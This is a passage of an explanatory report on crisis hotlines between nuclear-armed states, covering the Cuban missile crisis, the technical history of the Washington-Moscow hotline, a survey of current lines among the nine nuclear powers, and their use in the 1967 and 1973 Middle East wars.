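# Crisis communication between nuclear powers in an age of cyber, space and AI systems

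## What are crisis channels between nuclear powers, and how do they work?

A crisis communication channel is an established way for rival governments or militaries to reach each other quickly in an emergency. Nine states have nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea), and most of them have at least one such channel with another of the nine. The best known is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, in service since August 1963. It has always carried written messages, at first by teleprinter and now by e-mail, although films show it as a red telephone.

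A crisis channel lets one government explain what it is doing, or ask what the other is doing, before either acts on a guess. Much of the equipment and procedure dates from the Cold War, and some specialists doubt that it will remain reliable. *Securing the Signal* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) warns that the channels are increasingly open to political manipulation and technical exploitation. *Lost Signals* (Murphy, 2026) asks whether leaders can still trust the hotlines in a crisis.

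### Deterrence and the ways it can fail

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an adversary from attacking by threatening a response that would do it more harm than an attack could gain. The adversary's leaders have to know which acts would bring that response and believe that it would come. They also have to believe that it won't come if they hold back. If they expect to be attacked anyway, waiting looks as dangerous as striking, and they have a reason to strike first. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Bunn (2026) puts this pre-emptive motive at the top of his list of reasons a leader might use nuclear weapons first.

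Deterrence depends on signals, the words or acts by which a state tries to tell another its intentions, and signals are easy to misread. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and put a naval blockade around the island. Its Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and long-range missiles, went to the second-highest level of alert for the first time. The commander, on his own authority, sent messages about his force's readiness uncoded because he thought it important for the Soviets to know (Chang and Kornbluh 1998). He meant them as a warning, but the Soviets could as easily have taken them as a sign of preparations for a first strike.

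Escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, is deliberate when a leader chooses it and expects to gain by it. In one of Bunn's examples, the leaders of a state facing a devastating defeat order a limited nuclear strike, thinking they can deter the other side from retaliating.

Inadvertent escalation starts when one side does something that it did not expect the other to find so threatening. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, described this problem in a letter to President Kennedy on 26 October 1962 (*Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, 1962). A cannon, he wrote, is defensive when it guards a border and offensive when it clears the way for infantry, and "the same forms of weapons can have different interpretations". He insisted that the missiles in Cuba were there only for defence. Kennedy did not see them that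 way, and it is unclear how far Khrushchev believed this himself.

Accidental escalation results from a malfunction, a mistake or an unauthorised act rather than a leader's decision. It nearly happened twice within a couple of hours on 27 October 1962, according to Chang and Kornbluh's chronology. An American U-2 spy plane strayed over the Soviet far east because of a navigational error. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and the American fighters sent to help it were probably carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles. Around noon, a Soviet missile crew shot down another U-2 over Cuba, killing the pilot. Kennedy's advisers assumed that the Kremlin had ordered the attack to escalate the crisis, but Soviet commanders on the island had made the decision themselves.

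A channel helps most when there is an innocent explanation to give, as there was for the lost U-2. If a leader has already decided to escalate, the channel can carry only threats and offers. Channels are still useful in many other cases, since Bunn thinks deterrence makes a rational decision to start a nuclear war hard to imagine, while past crises point to the risk of miscalculation, accident and unauthorised use. He also notes that even a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of nuclear war adds up over the long term; over a century, it comes to nearly 10 per cent.

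The time leaders have to exchange messages depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. Satellites and radars provide early warning by detecting missile launches. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, so leaders have only minutes to judge a warning. American early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). The United States is now modernising its entire NC3 system.

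Many of these systems serve both nuclear forces and conventional forces or civilians. Nuclear forces' dependence on such shared systems is called entanglement, and it means that an attack aimed at one use also affects the other. If the same satellite watches for nuclear and conventional missiles, a state that disables it to win a conventional battle also removes part of its opponent's nuclear warning, and the opponent may conclude that a nuclear attack is coming.

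### Nearly twelve hours for one letter

In 1962 Washington and Moscow communicated through embassies, telegrams and go-betweens. Khrushchev's letter to Kennedy of 26 October took about eleven and a half hours to get from the American embassy in Moscow to the White House. A messenger brought it to the embassy at 4:43 p.m. local time (9:43 a.m. in Washington), and the State Department passed the text to the White House at 9:15 that evening. These times come from the department's heading on the letter, which the Marxists Internet Archive reprints in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962).

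Translation accounts for only part of that. The embassy dated its telegram 7 p.m. (noon in Washington), a little over two hours after the messenger came. By Chang and Kornbluh's account, the first of the telegram's four sections didn't reach the State Department until 6 p.m. Washington time, and the last arrived at 9 p.m.

The letter outlined a settlement in which the Soviet Union would send no more arms to Cuba, the United States would promise not to invade, and the Soviet specialists would then have no reason to stay. At nine the next morning, before Kennedy's advisers had answered, Radio Moscow began to broadcast another letter with a harder condition, the removal of American missiles from Turkey. The White House read the full text off a news-monitoring ticker at 11:03. The advisers had two offers from Khrushchev and spent the day arguing over which to answer. They settled on the private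 letter, and to save time Kennedy released his reply to the press as he sent it to Moscow.

By the last day both leaders were negotiating in public because it was quicker. On 28 October Khrushchev announced in a broadcast that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. Kennedy replied at once "even though the official text has not yet reached me", as he wrote in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962). Broadcasting saved hours, but it exposed each offer to allies and publics who might make it harder to accept. Most of Kennedy's advisers, for example, feared that openly trading away the missiles in Turkey would split NATO.

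### The memorandum of 20 June 1963

The idea of a direct line predated the crisis. The strategist Thomas Schelling proposed one in 1958, and Jess Gorkin, editor of the American magazine *Parade*, campaigned for it in 1960. According to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a technical history on the blog Electrospaces, the American military and State Department diplomats disliked the idea of a president talking to the Russians without their knowledge.

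By the summer of 1962, the American and Soviet disarmament proposals both included better communication between heads of government, according to *Hot Line Agreements* by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). But the Soviet proposal tied this to general and complete disarmament, on which nobody could agree. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States dropped that connection. In a working paper of 12 December 1962, it proposed a communications link and other measures that the two sides could adopt together or one at a time. In *Nuclear Hotlines*, Miller (2020) quotes the paper's warning that in a crisis "erroneous assessments may dictate a rapid and disproportionate response". Moscow accepted the link on 5 April 1963, to some surprise in Washington, and the two delegations in Geneva signed the memorandum on 20 June. Miller counts it as the first bilateral arms control agreement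 between the superpowers.

The short *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), in FAS's copy, establishes the link for "use in time of emergency". It requires each government to maintain the part on its own territory, keep it working continuously and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. An annex covers the engineering and specifies who supplies which machines and spare parts, and who pays.

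### How the first hotline worked

The hotline's main circuit was a cable that ran from Washington under the Atlantic to London, then through Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. It could carry messages both ways at once. A radio circuit through Tangier in Morocco served as the back-up and carried the operators' service messages. The back-up was needed because accidents damaged the cable. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* records that a Danish bulldozer driver cut it near Copenhagen and that a Finnish farmer once ploughed it up.

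Each end had teleprinters, typewriter-like machines that turn keystrokes into electrical pulses and print incoming messages. Each side wrote in its own language, so the United States sent Moscow four sets with the Latin alphabet, and the Soviet Union sent Washington four with the Cyrillic.

A cipher machine that used one-time tape sat between the teleprinter and the line. The teleprinter represented each character as five binary digits. The cipher machine read random digits from a punched tape and combined them with the message digits using exclusive or, an operation that gives 1 when two digits differ and 0 when they match. If a letter was 10110 and the next stretch of tape was 01101, the line carried 11011. The receiving machine combined 11011 with 01101 from an identical tape to recover 10110. The operators then destroyed the tape. As long as the tape was truly random, kept secret and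 used only once, an eavesdropper could not work out the message from the intercepted digits, because any message of the same length could have produced them with some tape.

This method suited two governments that did not trust each other. A Norwegian firm sold the machines commercially for about $1,000 each, so neither side had to show the other its own ciphers. Each government made the tapes for its outgoing messages, so couriers had to carry tapes regularly. Under the annex, American tapes for the Moscow terminal went through the Soviet embassy in Washington, but *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* says the American embassy in Moscow handed them over.

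Incoming Russian messages printed out at the Pentagon, in the military's national command centre, where two-person teams kept watch around the clock. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, learned only in 1967 that the line did not end in the White House, and had it extended there. When a real message came in, the staff locked the doors and from then on answered directly to the president. The duty officer, called the Presidential Translator, read the message and decided whether it was urgent enough to telephone the president with an oral translation. Otherwise he sent a rough written translation, followed by a final one prepared with State Department translators.

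The receiving side translates each message, an arrangement meant to preserve the nuances of the original. The sender is committed to words in a language its leader knows well, and the recipient relies on its own translators. But the sender never sees the translation that the other leader acts on.

Operators test the line all day. Washington sends a test message every even hour and Moscow every odd hour, so a silence of more than an hour or so means that something is wrong. The first American test, on 30 August 1963, was the typists' sentence about the quick brown fox, which contains every letter of the alphabet. Moscow answered with a poetic description of the city's setting sun. The tests must avoid politics and propaganda, and operators mostly pick poems, short stories and passages on nature or the arts.

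The old teleprinters sent about 66 words a minute. At that speed, Khrushchev's letter of roughly 3,000 words would have reached the Pentagon in about 45 minutes.

### Why text and not voice

One reason was that hardly any voice encryption in the early 1960s was strong enough for heads of government, and the better methods of the following decade were national secrets that neither side could share.

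The designers also had a better reason for choosing text, which still applies now that the technical one has gone. On a telephone call, someone who may be tired or angry has to give some answer on the spot, through an interpreter. A written message gives the reader time to consult and the writer time to revise, and it leaves both governments with a record of the exact words. Text is a compromise, much faster than the telegrams of 1962 but deliberately slower than talk. It loses tone of voice and the quick follow-up question, which some crises might need. In *Close Calls*, Taylor and Bean (2022) found that the institutions behind hotlines have worked with several competing ideas of what "communication" is. Those differences have practical effects when choosing between text and voice.

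Since about 1990, a telephone link separate from the hotline, the Direct Voice Link, has connected the presidents' offices in Washington and Moscow. Staff schedule most calls in advance so that interpreters can be there. Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline* reports that the link later gained video, which Presidents Biden and Putin first used on 7 December 2021. The link shares the hotline's satellites.

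### From cable to computer network

The first upgrade to the hotline added satellite circuits. Under an agreement of 30 September 1971, the United States provided one through Intelsat, a commercial system whose satellites stay over a fixed point on the equator, and the Soviet Union provided another through four Molniya satellites on long elliptical orbits that rise high over the north. The American ground station had to switch from one Molniya to the next every four hours. After years of testing, the circuits entered service in January 1978. The two governments then closed the radio circuit and kept the cable in reserve. Neither side depended any longer on a single route or on the other's equipment alone. But the hotline was entangled with civilian systems long before entanglement became a concern, since the first cable was an ordinary transatlantic telephone cable and one of the satellite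 circuits ran on a commercial system.

President Reagan proposed adding fax machines in May 1983, the two governments signed an agreement on 17 July 1984, and the machines were working by 1986. They sent a page in well under a minute and could carry maps, charts and handwriting. A position on a map is much harder to mistranslate than a paragraph about fleet movements. The encryption worked on the same principle as the one-time tape, but the random digits were stored on floppy disks. Operators kept the teleprinters running alongside the fax machines until 1988, when they trusted fax enough to switch the teleprinters off.

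Since 1 January 2008, the hotline has been a dedicated computer network running over two satellite links and a fibre-optic cable. Leaders' messages are sent by e-mail, and the operators coordinate by chat. Transmission is close to instantaneous, so nearly all the delay comes from the time people take to draft messages, translate them and make decisions.

### Leaders' hotlines, military lines and risk reduction centres

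Other governments copied the Washington-Moscow line, and new kinds of channel grew up below it. They differ mainly in who sits at each end.

A leaders' hotline differs from other channels because it connects heads of state or government, who can order forces to stop. Miller, drawing on Schelling, says it can be used to keep a crisis from becoming a war, to agree on limits if war comes, and to end the war. Miller also notes that leaders writing directly to each other can move faster than the diplomats and intelligence officers who know more. Some hotlines serve other purposes. *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* (2006), published by the Dutch institute Clingendael, argues that governments have come to value hotlines more for prestige than for their use in a crisis. The United States and India agreed on one in 2015, though they are friends.

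Military lines connect officers or defence ministries. Defence chiefs have hotlines, and lower-ranking officers use deconfliction lines to keep forces operating near each other from colliding. *Atlas of Crisis Communications* (Walker and Facini, 2022) includes American-Russian deconfliction lines for Syria and the war in Ukraine. Miller calls deconfliction crisis prevention, as distinct from crisis management. If two colonels can settle a near-miss between aircraft within the hour, their presidents do not have to take a position on it. But the colonels cannot speak for national intentions, and a line is of little use if officers need permission from above to use it.

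Risk reduction centres are permanently staffed offices that exchange notifications. These are messages in an agreed format that tell another state about an event before or soon after it happens. Under a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, the leaders' hotline was to carry some of them, such as notices of missile launches that the other side might misunderstand. In 1985 the negotiation scholar William Ury proposed a joint crisis-control centre. In 1987 the superpowers agreed to a more modest arrangement, a national centre in each capital with a direct link between them, which opened on 1 April 1988. The State Department runs the American centre. The link switched to e-mail in late 1995, a dozen years before the leaders' hotline did. A launch notice needs no drafting and little translation. It is useful mostly because it is routine, so the other side's radar crews are expecting the missile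 when they see it.

In practice, the lines are not always easy to tell apart. Before the 2016 American election, President Obama used one of them to warn Moscow against interfering. Walker and Facini identify it as the cyber hotline, which the two countries had agreed on in 2013 for incidents in computer networks. Crypto Museum lists five lines that he might have used, including the hotline itself, but does not conclude which one it was.

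## Which nuclear powers can reach each other today?

The Kremlin denied that Obama used the "red phone" for his 2016 warning and said the conversation went over a regular closed line, according to TASS's *Moscow-Washington hotline not in use now*. It is therefore unclear when the world's most famous hotline last carried a real message, and even less clear when the others did.

### Ten pairs out of 36

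The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs. Walker and Facini's atlas, which covers what was public in July 2022, lists a communication line for ten of them. Five pairs have both a leaders' line and a military line, at least on paper: the United States and Russia, the United States and China, Russia and China, India and Pakistan, and India and China. Britain and France each have a leaders' line to Moscow. The United States has a leaders' line with India and very probably several with Britain. The tenth pair, Israel and Russia, had only a military line concerning Syria.

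The atlas lists no line for the other 26 pairs. Some of these are allies or partners, such as Britain and France or China and Pakistan, and can call each other on unpublicized secure telephones. The gaps between states that might fight are more worrying. North Korea is in eight of the 26 pairs, including one with the United States. Neither Britain nor France has a listed line to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *To the Point of Failure* (2022) also warns that some nuclear-armed states may have no direct line to their nuclear adversaries.

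The table shows the main lines between possible adversaries. Most of the founding dates come from the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *Hotline Agreements*, last reviewed in May 2020, because the atlas's tables appear to contain some errors. For example, they date the line between London and Moscow to 1996, although the agreement was signed in 1967.

| Line | Founded | Medium | Who answers | Latest public evidence |
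|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Russia, leaders | 1963 | E-mail and chat | Duty staff, for the two presidents | Moscow said in June 2026 that its hotlines with Washington work; in 2024 the Kremlin had said this one was not in use |
| US–Russia, deconfliction | 2022 | Telephone | US European Command; Russia's National Defence Management Centre | Two tests a day in November 2022 |
| US–China, leaders | 1998 | Telephone | Leaders' offices | No known use, according to Walker and Facini |
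| US–China, defence | 2008 | Telephone; video agreed in 2015 | Pentagon; Chinese defence ministry | Military contact restored in 2023; talks on further channels in November 2026 |
| India–Pakistan, military operations | 1971 | Telephone, reportedly now over fibre | The two directors general of military operations | Ceasefire call in May 2025 |
| India–Pakistan, foreign ministries | 2004 | Telephone over fibre | The most senior official in each ministry | Experts assumed by 2022 that it had lapsed |
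| India–China, leaders | Agreed 2010 | Telephone | Leaders' offices | On the 2022 list |
| India–China, border | Sixth line in 2021 | Telephone | Army commanders on each side | Opening of the sixth line |
| Russia–China, leaders | 1998 | Telephone | Leaders' offices | On the 2022 list |
| Russia–China, defence | 2008 | Telephone | Defence ministries | Reports of use before 2022 |
| France–Russia, leaders | 1966 | Text at first | Leaders' offices | On the 2022 list |
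| Britain–Russia, leaders | 1967 | Text at first | Leaders' offices | On the 2022 list |
| NATO–Russia, military | Cold War; revived 2015 | Telephone | NATO's commander in Europe; chief of the Russian General Staff | Moscow said in October 2026 that the two sides use their emergency channel when needed |
| North Korea–South Korea | 1971 | Telephone, 33 lines | Mostly liaison officers | Pyongyang stopped answering in April 2023 |

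### A signature, a test call and an answer

An entry in a table like this may mean only that two governments once signed an agreement. For example, India and Pakistan agreed on a terrorism hotline in 2011, after the 2008 attack on Mumbai, but Walker and Facini could not confirm that it ever came online.

A working line needs people at both ends and regular test calls to confirm that the equipment works and somebody is on duty. The American and Russian militaries set up their deconfliction line for the war in Ukraine in the first days of March 2022. Within the week, the Pentagon's spokesman said that when the US side tested it, "they did pick up the other end", according to AFP's *US, Russian militaries set up 'deconfliction line'* (2022). Reuters' *U.S., Russia have used their military hotline once so far* reports that by that November a Russian speaker from US European Command was testing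 the line twice a day from Wiesbaden in Germany.

A working hotline doesn't prove that anyone will take a real call, because answering is a political decision. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024) found in its paper on India and Pakistan that governments had shut themselves off from hotlines that were technically and procedurally available. A leader may not want to be seen talking to the enemy, or may want the other side to worry for a while.

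Governments usually announce agreements to set up hotlines, mention tests now and then, and seldom confirm a real exchange. An unnamed official told Reuters that the Ukraine line had been used once, apart from tests, but would not say exactly what had prompted the call. The historian Bernd Greiner said "We don't know" when asked in DW's *Ukraine war* (2023) whether Washington and Moscow had used their hotline since the invasion.

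### Washington and Moscow

In November 2024 TASS asked Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, whether the 1963 hotline was still active. He said it was not, and that the Russian and American presidents now had a special protected channel that could also carry video, but had not used it recently. At that time, the last call between the two countries' presidents had been on 12 February 2022, twelve days before Russia invaded Ukraine.

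Peskov's "no" is hard to reconcile with the test messages that operators exchange every hour. He may have meant only that the presidents no longer write to each other on the line, since the protected channel he described sounds like the Direct Voice Link. Later, in June 2026, the Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov told the newspaper *Izvestia* that the hotlines between the two countries were still working, according to Куницына's *Рябков заявил о сохранении элементов стратегической стабильности с США* on the Russian news site Vesti. He also said that agreements covering ballistic missile launches and large strategic exercises survived and that Moscow did not intend to dismantle them. He did not name a particular line or give a date for a test, so his statement is good evidence of Russian policy but weaker evidence that any one circuit works.

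The US and Russian presidents resumed telephone calls in February 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office. On 9 October 2026 they agreed by telephone to continue their personal contacts, according to РИА Новости's *Путин и Трамп договорились продолжить личные контакты* (2026). Such calls show that the two staffs can connect the presidents when both want to talk. They don't show whether one president could urgently reach the other in the middle of the night.

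Military contact has also recovered. The United States halted it just before the invasion, but on 5 February 2026, the United States and Russia agreed to re-establish a high-level dialogue to avoid miscalculation, Reuters (2026) reported. The agreement followed talks in Abu Dhabi, where General Alexus Grynkewich, who commands US European Command and NATO's forces in Europe, met Russian officers. It lets him, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other American commanders talk regularly with the staff of General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, according to The Washington Times (2026).

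Ryan (2026), in *The U.S. and Russian Militaries Are Talking Again*, writes that channels between the two militaries never completely closed after 2021, although calls were infrequent. The word "re-establish" therefore overstates the earlier silence. Ryan, who served 30 years in the US Army and took part in many such exchanges, doubts that the new dialogue will help as much as people hope, partly because the two command structures don't match. Gerasimov commands all the Russian services and is also first deputy defence minister. His apparent counterpart, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, is the senior American officer in uniform but commands none of the services. Grynkewich commands forces in Europe, but he has no obvious counterpart in Russia and is not the right person to discuss the Pacific or strategic nuclear weapons. An officer who takes a call may therefore have to ask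 someone else before he can promise anything.

The lines can be open even when the two governments are not discussing nuclear risk. On 20 October 2026, Ryabkov said he saw no basis for resuming their dialogue on strategic stability (Миронов, 2026, *В МИД не видят возможности для возобновления диалога с США о стратстабильности*). He said there were no arms control talks either, apart from occasional meetings on the margins of UN gatherings and other conferences.

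### Washington and Beijing

China and the United States have as many kinds of crisis line as Russia and the United States do, but there is much less evidence that they use them. The leaders' hotline opened during President Clinton's visit to China in June 1998. The defence telephone link followed ten years later, and separate lines cover cyber and space incidents. Walker and Facini found that the military link had rarely been used and that Lloyd Austin, then the American defence secretary, had been frustrated that he could not reach his Chinese counterparts.

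The obstacle to communication between Washington and Beijing is mostly political. China suspended high-level military communications in 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, and the two sides restored them in 2023. Also in 2023, China refused to respond after the surveillance balloon incident, which the Institute for Security and Technology counts among the breakdowns "when it matters most". Washington sees the line as a safety device that should work best when relations are worst. Beijing has treated contact as part of the relationship, and therefore as something it can withdraw to show displeasure. In this view, a reliable hotline might even encourage American ships and aircraft to take more risks near China, because their commanders would expect to be able to defuse any incident by phone.

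Relations were warmer in late 2025 and 2026. In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, Austin's successor, announced that he and the Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, had agreed to set up military channels to handle problems as they arose. By September 2026 the two sides were discussing better communication channels before a visit to Washington by President Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026).

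On 2 and 3 November the two militaries met in Washington for the fourth session of their Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that the American side spoke afterwards of "additional channels" and of ways to communicate "expediently and effectively". So at least some of the channels were still under discussion a year after Hegseth's announcement. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) does not mention additional channels and emphasises carrying out what the two presidents had agreed. Asked about reports that Hegseth might soon visit, a Chinese spokesman said only that the defence establishments were coordinating their dialogues at different levels.

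A principal director from the Pentagon's policy office and a senior colonel who is deputy director of a bureau led the two delegations. Officials at that level can agree on who should call whom, but they could not commit their countries to answering in a crisis. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reports that later in the month, from 18 to 20 November, the two militaries reviewed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air and settled an agenda for 2027. These meetings are an improvement on the silence of 2022, but they took place on dates that both sides had chosen, in a year when both wanted good relations. Neither government has reported a surprise test of the telephone link.

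### India's lines to Pakistan and China

Pakistan and India formally have at least five lines, but the one that works is the oldest, which connects their directors general of military operations, the generals who run each army's day-to-day deployments. CSIS's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in South Asia* describes it as the most consistently used of the links, in service since 1971. It was known for being noisy and unreliable until it reportedly got a fibre-optic upgrade. On 10 May 2025, after four days of air and missile strikes, the two generals used it to agree to stop firing.

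The other hotlines between India and Pakistan are in worse shape than the one between their military offices. The prime ministers' hotline runs through the same two offices, and the governments have switched it off and on several times. Outsiders don't seem to know whether sector commanders along the Line of Control, the military boundary in Kashmir, still have hotlines. In 2004 the two countries agreed on a line between their foreign ministries for use in a nuclear incident, but experts now presume it no longer works. The Arms Control Association found no direct link between the two nuclear command authorities as of 2020. If a warhead caught fire in transit or a missile went off course, the explanation would probably have to go through the generals who deal daily with shelling and infiltration along the boundary. These generals at least know each other's routines, which officials on a disused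 nuclear line would not.

India's hotlines to China include several between military commanders along the disputed Himalayan border. The prime ministers agreed on a hotline in 2010, and later agreements added lines for the foreign ministers and the armies. According to press reports that Walker and Facini collected, the sixth line between ground commanders opened in August 2021 and connects Indian troops in northern Sikkim with Chinese troops in Tibet. A higher-level military line, from India's director general of military operations to China's Western Theatre Command, was supposed to become operational in 2020, but Walker and Facini could not tell whether it did.

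### Moscow's other lines

The hotline between the leaders of Russia and China opened on 3 May 1998 and was China's first with a foreign head of state. The two defence ministries added their own in 2008 and have mostly used it to discuss the international situation, which is closer to diplomacy than to crisis control. The two countries have also agreed to notify each other of missile launches. Their leaders are on good terms and speak often, so there is almost no public evidence of how these lines would work between enemies.

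By contrast, Russia's relations with Western Europe are hostile, but the lines are old. France got its link to Moscow in 1966 and Britain in 1967, both modelled on the Washington–Moscow hotline. In October 2026 a Russian report mentioned that President Emmanuel Macron intended to create a direct channel to Russia (Петров (2026), in *МИД РФ подтвердил наличие экстренной линии связи между Россией и НАТО*). Macron would probably not need a new channel if he had a working hotline, so either the 1966 line has fallen out of use or he wants a channel for ordinary negotiation. It is unclear from the report which is true.

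In the same article, Alexander Grushko, another Russian deputy foreign minister, says that an emergency channel with NATO exists and that the two sides use it when they need to. Little other contact remains. In October 2021 Russia suspended its mission to NATO and the alliance's military liaison mission in Moscow, and it told NATO's members to approach the Russian ambassador in Belgium instead. A month after Grushko spoke, Jared Kushner, President Trump's special envoy, called for emergency hotlines between Russia, NATO and Europe once the war in Ukraine ends, according to Коммерсантъ's *Кушнер назвал необходимыми горячие линии между Россией и НАТО* (2026). He wanted communication that nobody could interrupt and openness about troop movements. Grushko and Kushner could both be right if Grushko meant a telephone line between two military headquarters and Kushner meant a whole system of contact.

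### North Korea and Israel

North Korea's best-documented lines run to South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons. They pass through Panmunjom, in the demilitarized zone between the two countries. Of the 33 telephone lines, five are for daily contact, 21 for negotiations and seven for transport and trade. A hotline between the two countries' leaders opened on 20 April 2018.

The two Koreas have enough equipment, with 33 lines between them, but Pyongyang treats answering as a favour that it can withdraw. It stopped answering in February 2016, after the South closed a jointly run industrial park, and resumed on 3 January 2018, when the two sides talked for 20 minutes. In April 2023 it again stopped answering the South's routine calls.

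The closest thing the United States has to a direct military line to North Korea is the telephone at Panmunjom between the North Korean army and the UN Command, the American-led headquarters that oversees the 1953 armistice. In 2023 the Command asked North Korea about Travis King, an American soldier who had run across the border, and received an acknowledgement about two weeks later. The duty officers on the line can handle a stray soldier or the return of remains, but those on the North Korean side are far below Kim Jong Un in the chain of command.

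Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and it has no publicly known standing crisis line with a nuclear-armed rival. In 2015 it set up a line with Russia so that Israeli aircraft striking targets in Syria would not clash with Russian forces there. Walker and Facini report that communication on that line had "effectively ceased" by 2022. Israel can easily reach Washington. It has no diplomatic relations with Pakistan or North Korea, and a message to either would have to go through a third party.

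### Why every line has two ends

No multilateral hotline connects nuclear-armed states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK*, which outlines one proposed remedy. NATO's line to Moscow is only a partial exception because, although the alliance has three nuclear-armed members, the commander who answers the line cannot speak for French or British nuclear forces.

Crisis lines link pairs of states partly because governments set them up for one rivalry at a time, and during the Cold War the US-Soviet rivalry mattered far more than the rest. A line between two governments is also much easier to build, because they have to agree on only one set of machines, one encryption method and two languages. A third member would need its own copy of every key and another translation of every message, and it could read whatever the first two wrote. Recognition is probably another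 obstacle. Including North Korea in a line for all nine nuclear powers would mean recognizing it as one, which Washington has been reluctant to do, and Israel would have to acknowledge nuclear weapons it has never confirmed having.

Agreements to exchange routine notices can include more than two states. The main agreements on giving notice of missile launches are bilateral, but the Hague Code of Conduct asks its 145 subscribing states to announce launches in advance, as Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) explains. China and North Korea have not subscribed to it.

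Privacy is valuable in a crisis, as it was when Kennedy secretly offered to remove US missiles from Turkey. But the number of private lines needed to connect every pair of states grows quickly, from three for three states to six for four and ten for five, and no state can hear what the others say to each other.

If the United States fired land-based missiles at North Korea from the American Great Plains, they would cross Russia and head for targets close to the Chinese border. Washington would have about half an hour to convince both Moscow and Beijing that they were not under attack. It would write to Moscow and telephone Beijing, using different translators. Moscow and Beijing could compare what they had been told on their own line, where no American could correct a mistake, and they might take an innocent difference in wording for two different stories.

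If India moved missiles during a dispute with China, it would naturally try to calm Pakistan by explaining that they were meant for the Chinese border. But Pakistan and China are close partners, so Pakistan might pass that explanation to Beijing within the hour.

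## Have hotlines helped in real crises?

For almost four years the Washington–Moscow hotline carried only tests and New Year greetings. The first real message reached the Pentagon at 7:59 a.m. on 5 June 1967. Israel had attacked Egypt that morning, and Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, wanted the United States to press the Israelis to stop. He and President Johnson exchanged 20 messages before the war ended on 10 June, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. This is the best-documented use of a hotline because the US government later released the texts, along with the minute at which operators sent them and the president read them.

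### Six days in June 1967

Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, was in Washington that week helping with the replies. In November 1968 he went through the texts with a White House aide, whose notes are in Davis's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He recalled that the Soviet side asked more than once when Johnson would be at the machine. Johnson's first reply took two minutes to reach Moscow. Thompson remembered that it greeted "Comrade Kosygin", because the American operators had asked the Moscow operators for the proper form of address. The Russians wondered whether the president was making fun of them. The official copy of Johnson's *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967) has "Chairman Kosygin", so either the operators added the greeting or Thompson misremembered.

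The hotline carried messages quickly, but decisions could still be slow. At about 10 a.m. on 6 June, Johnson suggested that Moscow support a UN resolution calling for a ceasefire and a prompt withdrawal behind the old armistice lines. Kosygin took more than eight hours to answer. Meanwhile, the Soviet delegate in New York accepted a simple ceasefire with no withdrawal, and Washington gladly held Moscow to it. Thompson thought the Americans would probably have agreed to include withdrawal. The Soviet problem was poor coordination between Moscow and its delegate, which a line to Washington could not fix.

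Two days later the hotline worked as its designers had intended. Israeli forces had attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States was sending aircraft, which the Soviets might have mistaken for the start of an American intervention. Johnson told Kosygin at 11 a.m. what the aircraft were for and received a reply at 12:20 p.m., according to the list of messages in The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*. Thompson called this "a very successful use of the hot line" and said it made a big impression on the Russians. It is probably the clearest success on record, although nobody knows whether Moscow would have reacted to the aircraft without the message.

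The morning of 10 June was more dangerous. Israeli troops were advancing in Syria, and Kosygin wrote that unless they stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would act on its own, which might lead to a clash and "a grave catastrophe". Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that the threatened steps included military ones. CIA director Richard Helms recalled that for the first couple of hours, people in the White House Situation Room spoke in the lowest voices he had ever heard at such a meeting (Saunders, in *Memorandum for the Record*).

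Some of those present thought Moscow might be testing them and that too polite an answer would look like backing down. Johnson still chose to send Kosygin a calm, reassuring written reply. He also agreed to turn the American Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean as a warning, after Helms pointed out that the Soviet submarines following it would report the change of course at once.

The times in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* show that the exchange was quick. The two leaders exchanged six messages between 8:48 a.m. and noon. Each Soviet message took 12 to 21 minutes to get from the Moscow operators to Johnson, including a rough translation. He and his advisers then took 11 to 45 minutes to settle each answer.

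The effect of the exchange is harder to judge. Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, left the meeting early to press the Israeli ambassador to accept a ceasefire, so Kosygin may have got some of what he wanted by making the threat. But tension eased mainly because the fighting was ending, which Johnson's advisers learned from the televised UN Security Council debate.

### The alert of October 1973

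In the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, the superpowers used the hotline for a complaint but apparently sent the most alarming message another way. On 23 October, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, protested over the hotline that Israel had broken the ceasefire the superpowers had sponsored. His *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973) arrived at 12:36 p.m., and President Nixon answered 34 minutes later. Nixon said he understood that the Egyptians had committed the violations, but promised to insist that Israel respect the ceasefire.

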